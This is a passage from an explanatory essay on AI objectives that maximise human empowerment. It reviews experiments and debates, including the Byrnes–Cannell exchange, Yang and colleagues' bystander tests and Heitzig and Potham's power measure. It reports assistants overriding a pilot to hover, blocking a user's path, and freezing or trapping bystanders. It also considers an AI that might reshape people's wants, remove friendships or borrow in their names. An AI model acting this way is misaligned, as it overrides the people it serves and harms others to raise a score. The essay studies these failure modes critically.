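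A simpler layout, a room of 5 × 5 cells with a dead-end passage three cells long, shows why. After one step, the leader can be in any of five cells if it starts in the middle of the room, three if it starts inside the passage and two if it starts at the passage's end. A score with a one-step horizon therefore falls as the leader approaches the apple, which gives an assistant that gives weight to later steps a reason to stop it. Over twelve steps, the leader can reach 28 cells if the passage is open but only 25 if the assistant blocks it. Raising the discount factor alone can't correct the mistake, because it only gives more weight to later scores, which also have a one-step horizon.

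A longer horizon isn't always better either. Franzmeyer and colleagues also tested the method from *Assistance via Empowerment* (Du et al., 2020), which later did worse than random help in *Overcooked*. The assistant opened the door only with horizons of two to five steps and left the passage free only with horizons of one or two, so only a horizon of two passed both tests. Franzmeyer and colleagues suspect that the method's estimate mixed the assistant's own options with the leader's.

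Immediate choice did well in harder games. In one, two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it, and the assistant learned to perform about as well as one rewarded for the apples. In a game of tag, three assistants using immediate choice protected the leader from pursuers better than assistants that shared the leader's reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues attribute this to immediate choice providing feedback at every step, whereas the shared reward mostly arrived when the leader was caught.

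But in both games they calculated the leader's choice directly from its trained policy, so the assistants didn't have to estimate it. Oddly, a leader that knows exactly where it wants to go has almost no immediate choice. The measure still worked here because a leader with several apples or escape routes nearby was usually doing well.

### Options that nobody may spend

The blocked apple is a small case of a general objection to AI that empowers people. Using an option often means giving up others. Byrnes argues that an AI that maximised people's empowerment would want them to accumulate resources without spending them on what they value, such as beauty, friendship or fun. It would also prefer people who didn't want to spend them. Charlie Steiner made a similar objection in the comments on Cannell's post, comparing people's different goals to rivers that all end in the same ocean.

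Byrnes imagines a system of contracts that coordinates people better than trust and friendship do. An AI might introduce the contracts and remove people's feelings of friendship, because people could then achieve more. Friendship has usually gone along with having more options, but an AI that searches hard for ways to increase options will find the exceptions. Byrnes calls this a problem of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stands for once someone optimises it.

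Another reader described an experiment that gives some support to the worry that a planner scored on its open options will avoid using them up. Du and colleagues' assistant was helping a pilot land a simulated spacecraft. When the designers gave empowerment too much weight, the assistant overrode the pilot and hovered, because a craft in the air can reach more places than one on the ground.

Cannell answered that the game was too short, and that a craft with limited fuel and a mission after landing would keep more options by landing safely. This is true for this craft only because hovering would eventually kill the pilot. With unlimited fuel, landing would keep more options only if it opened some that hovering did not. The same reader mentioned protesters who have themselves tied to a tree, deliberately giving up their freedom of movement. An assistant that kept untying them would defeat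 the protest.

### A date, a discount rate and a model of wants

Cannell's first reply was to set a target date. If an AI maximises people's empowerment in 2048, its objective doesn't depend on how they use that empowerment in 2049. Byrnes agreed that this would avoid the specific problem of an AI that never lets people use their empowerment.

The problem remains before that date, however. If someone's savings double every ten years, a holiday that costs 10 in 2028 leaves them with 40 less in 2048, so the AI would oppose the holiday. The AI could also make people thriftier until 2048, and its objective would give it no reason to undo this afterwards. It might borrow heavily in their name if the debts fell due after the score's horizon.

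Cannell doubts that a very capable AI would change people's minds, because it could create wealth more effectively by itself. But it could do both, and a maximiser will do both if changing people adds anything to the total. Cannell also argues that the AI has to preserve people's identity, or it would no longer be empowering the same people. Steiner replies that a maximiser would treat identity as a constraint and change whatever the constraint failed to protect.

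The second reply is to learn a discount rate from people, so that the AI would give up some later options for earlier ones. Suppose a person has an options score of 10 bits every year, and a holiday would reduce it to 9.9 bits from now on. With a discount factor of 0.9, the totals are 100 bits without the holiday and 99 with it. With a factor of 0.5, they are 20 and 19.8. No discount factor reverses the order, because the holiday lowers the score in every year and the sum leaves out the person's enjoyment of it. The AI could use a discount rate to decide when people should have their options, but not whether anything else is worth giving them up for.

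Spending money doesn't always reduce a person's options. Cannell says that money spent on a trip with friends mostly turns financial options into social ones, but accepts that an expensive meal eaten alone does not. If the trip led to enough new friendships, it might raise the score, and the AI would then approve of it because of the contacts rather than the fun.

Cannell's third reply answers the objection more directly. The AI would learn a separate model of what people want in the short term and use empowerment only for the long term. Suppose the holiday's enjoyment is worth 3 units and each bit of the options score is worth w. At a discount factor of 0.9, the holiday lowers the score by 1 bit, so it is worthwhile as long as w is below 3. At 0.99, it lowers the score by 10 bits, so w has to be below 0.3.

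The AI now depends on a weight and on a learned model of human wants, which empowerment was supposed to make unnecessary. Cannell thinks short-term wants are much easier to learn, which is plausible because people can say within hours whether they enjoyed a meal. But friendship and beauty matter to people in the distant future too, and a model of only short-term wants doesn't protect them there. Byrnes suspects that a learned model good enough to protect them would make the empowerment part unnecessary or harmful.

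Cannell argues against optimising directly for very specific values in the distant future because uncertainty accumulates and because of the optimizer's curse. But estimates of people's distant empowerment suffer from both problems too. Empowerment would have the advantage only if its estimates were more accurate than estimates of those specific values, and the supposed convergence of long-range plans doesn't establish that.

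### Other people's options

Even an AI that empowers its user as intended may do so at someone else's expense. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) tested this in random 5 × 5 grids containing a user, a bystander, an assistant and boxes that could block the way. The user and the bystander each walked to a goal, which then moved elsewhere. One kind of assistant maximised the user's effective empowerment over three steps, while another tried to infer the user's goal and help with it.

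Yang and colleagues counted a bystander as disempowered if the trained assistant left them with lower effective empowerment than an assistant that acted at random did. Each figure below is the share of 100 layouts in which the bystander was disempowered.

| The assistant can | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
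| move any box | 31% | 58% |
| move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Sometimes the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal. In other layouts it used boxes to build a narrow gap, which it then occupied. It also left a bystander trapped in a corner because freeing them didn't help the user.

In the corner case, doing nothing counts as harm because the comparison is with a random assistant, which sometimes moves the box by accident. The percentages also measure only how often bystanders lost influence, not how much.

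The assistant that inferred goals often froze the bystander, and Yang and colleagues think it did so to stop the bystander from interfering. The assistant that maximised empowerment had less reason to do this, because it calculated the user's options as if the bystander moved at random. If that explanation is right, this false assumption protected the bystander, and a more accurate world model might have made the assistant more harmful.

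Yang and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user earned significantly less reward. The assistant must also know what actions each bystander can take, which gets harder as more people are present.

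### Power as the ability to reach goals

A sum allows one person's gain to cancel another's loss. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a measure that limits such trades and replaces channel capacity with the ability to reach goals. A person's power is

W = log₂ X, where X = Σ V(g)^ζ.

The sum runs over the goals the person might have. V(g) is the probability that they would reach g, given a model of how people behave, including their habits and mistakes. With ζ = 2, someone who can reach either of two goals for certain has 1 bit of power, while someone with an even chance of reaching each of four has 0 bits.

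To combine people, they use

U = −(Σ 1/X)^η, with η above 1,

in the version with their suggested setting for inequality. If two people have 2 bits each, the sum in the bracket is 1/4 + 1/4 = 0.5. If one has 3 bits and the other 1, it is 0.625, which is worse. Once one of them falls to 1 bit, no amount of power for the other brings the sum back down to 0.5.

The exponent η does the same for trades over time. With η = 2 and no discounting, a person with 2 bits in each of two periods contributes −0.125 in total. If they have only 1 bit in the first period, the total can't exceed −0.25, however powerful they become in the second. An AI with this objective therefore can't justify keeping people nearly powerless now by promising them great power later.

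The AI still has no reason to want people to use their power. A holiday that puts other goals out of reach lowers X, whether or not the person enjoys it. The AI also considers possible goals without forming beliefs about which ones a person actually has. It therefore has no reason to make them want power, but also no reason to keep them wanting friendship, as long as they would still be as able to pursue it.

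Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive much of this approach from explicit axioms. They argue from simple examples that such an AI would tend to follow orders, accept correction and avoid irreversible changes. They leave larger-scale tests to a companion paper.

To guard against over-optimisation, their 2025 design also has the AI choose actions at random, each with a probability proportional to (−Q)^(−β), where Q is the action's estimated long-term value and is always negative. If two actions have values of −1 and −2 and β is 2, the AI takes the better-looking one 80% of the time. The other 20% of the time it avoids that action, which helps if the action's estimate was too high but is the worse choice if the estimate was correct. At β = 10 it takes the better-looking action 99.9% of the time, which leaves almost no protection, so the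 designer has to judge how reliable the estimates are before setting β.
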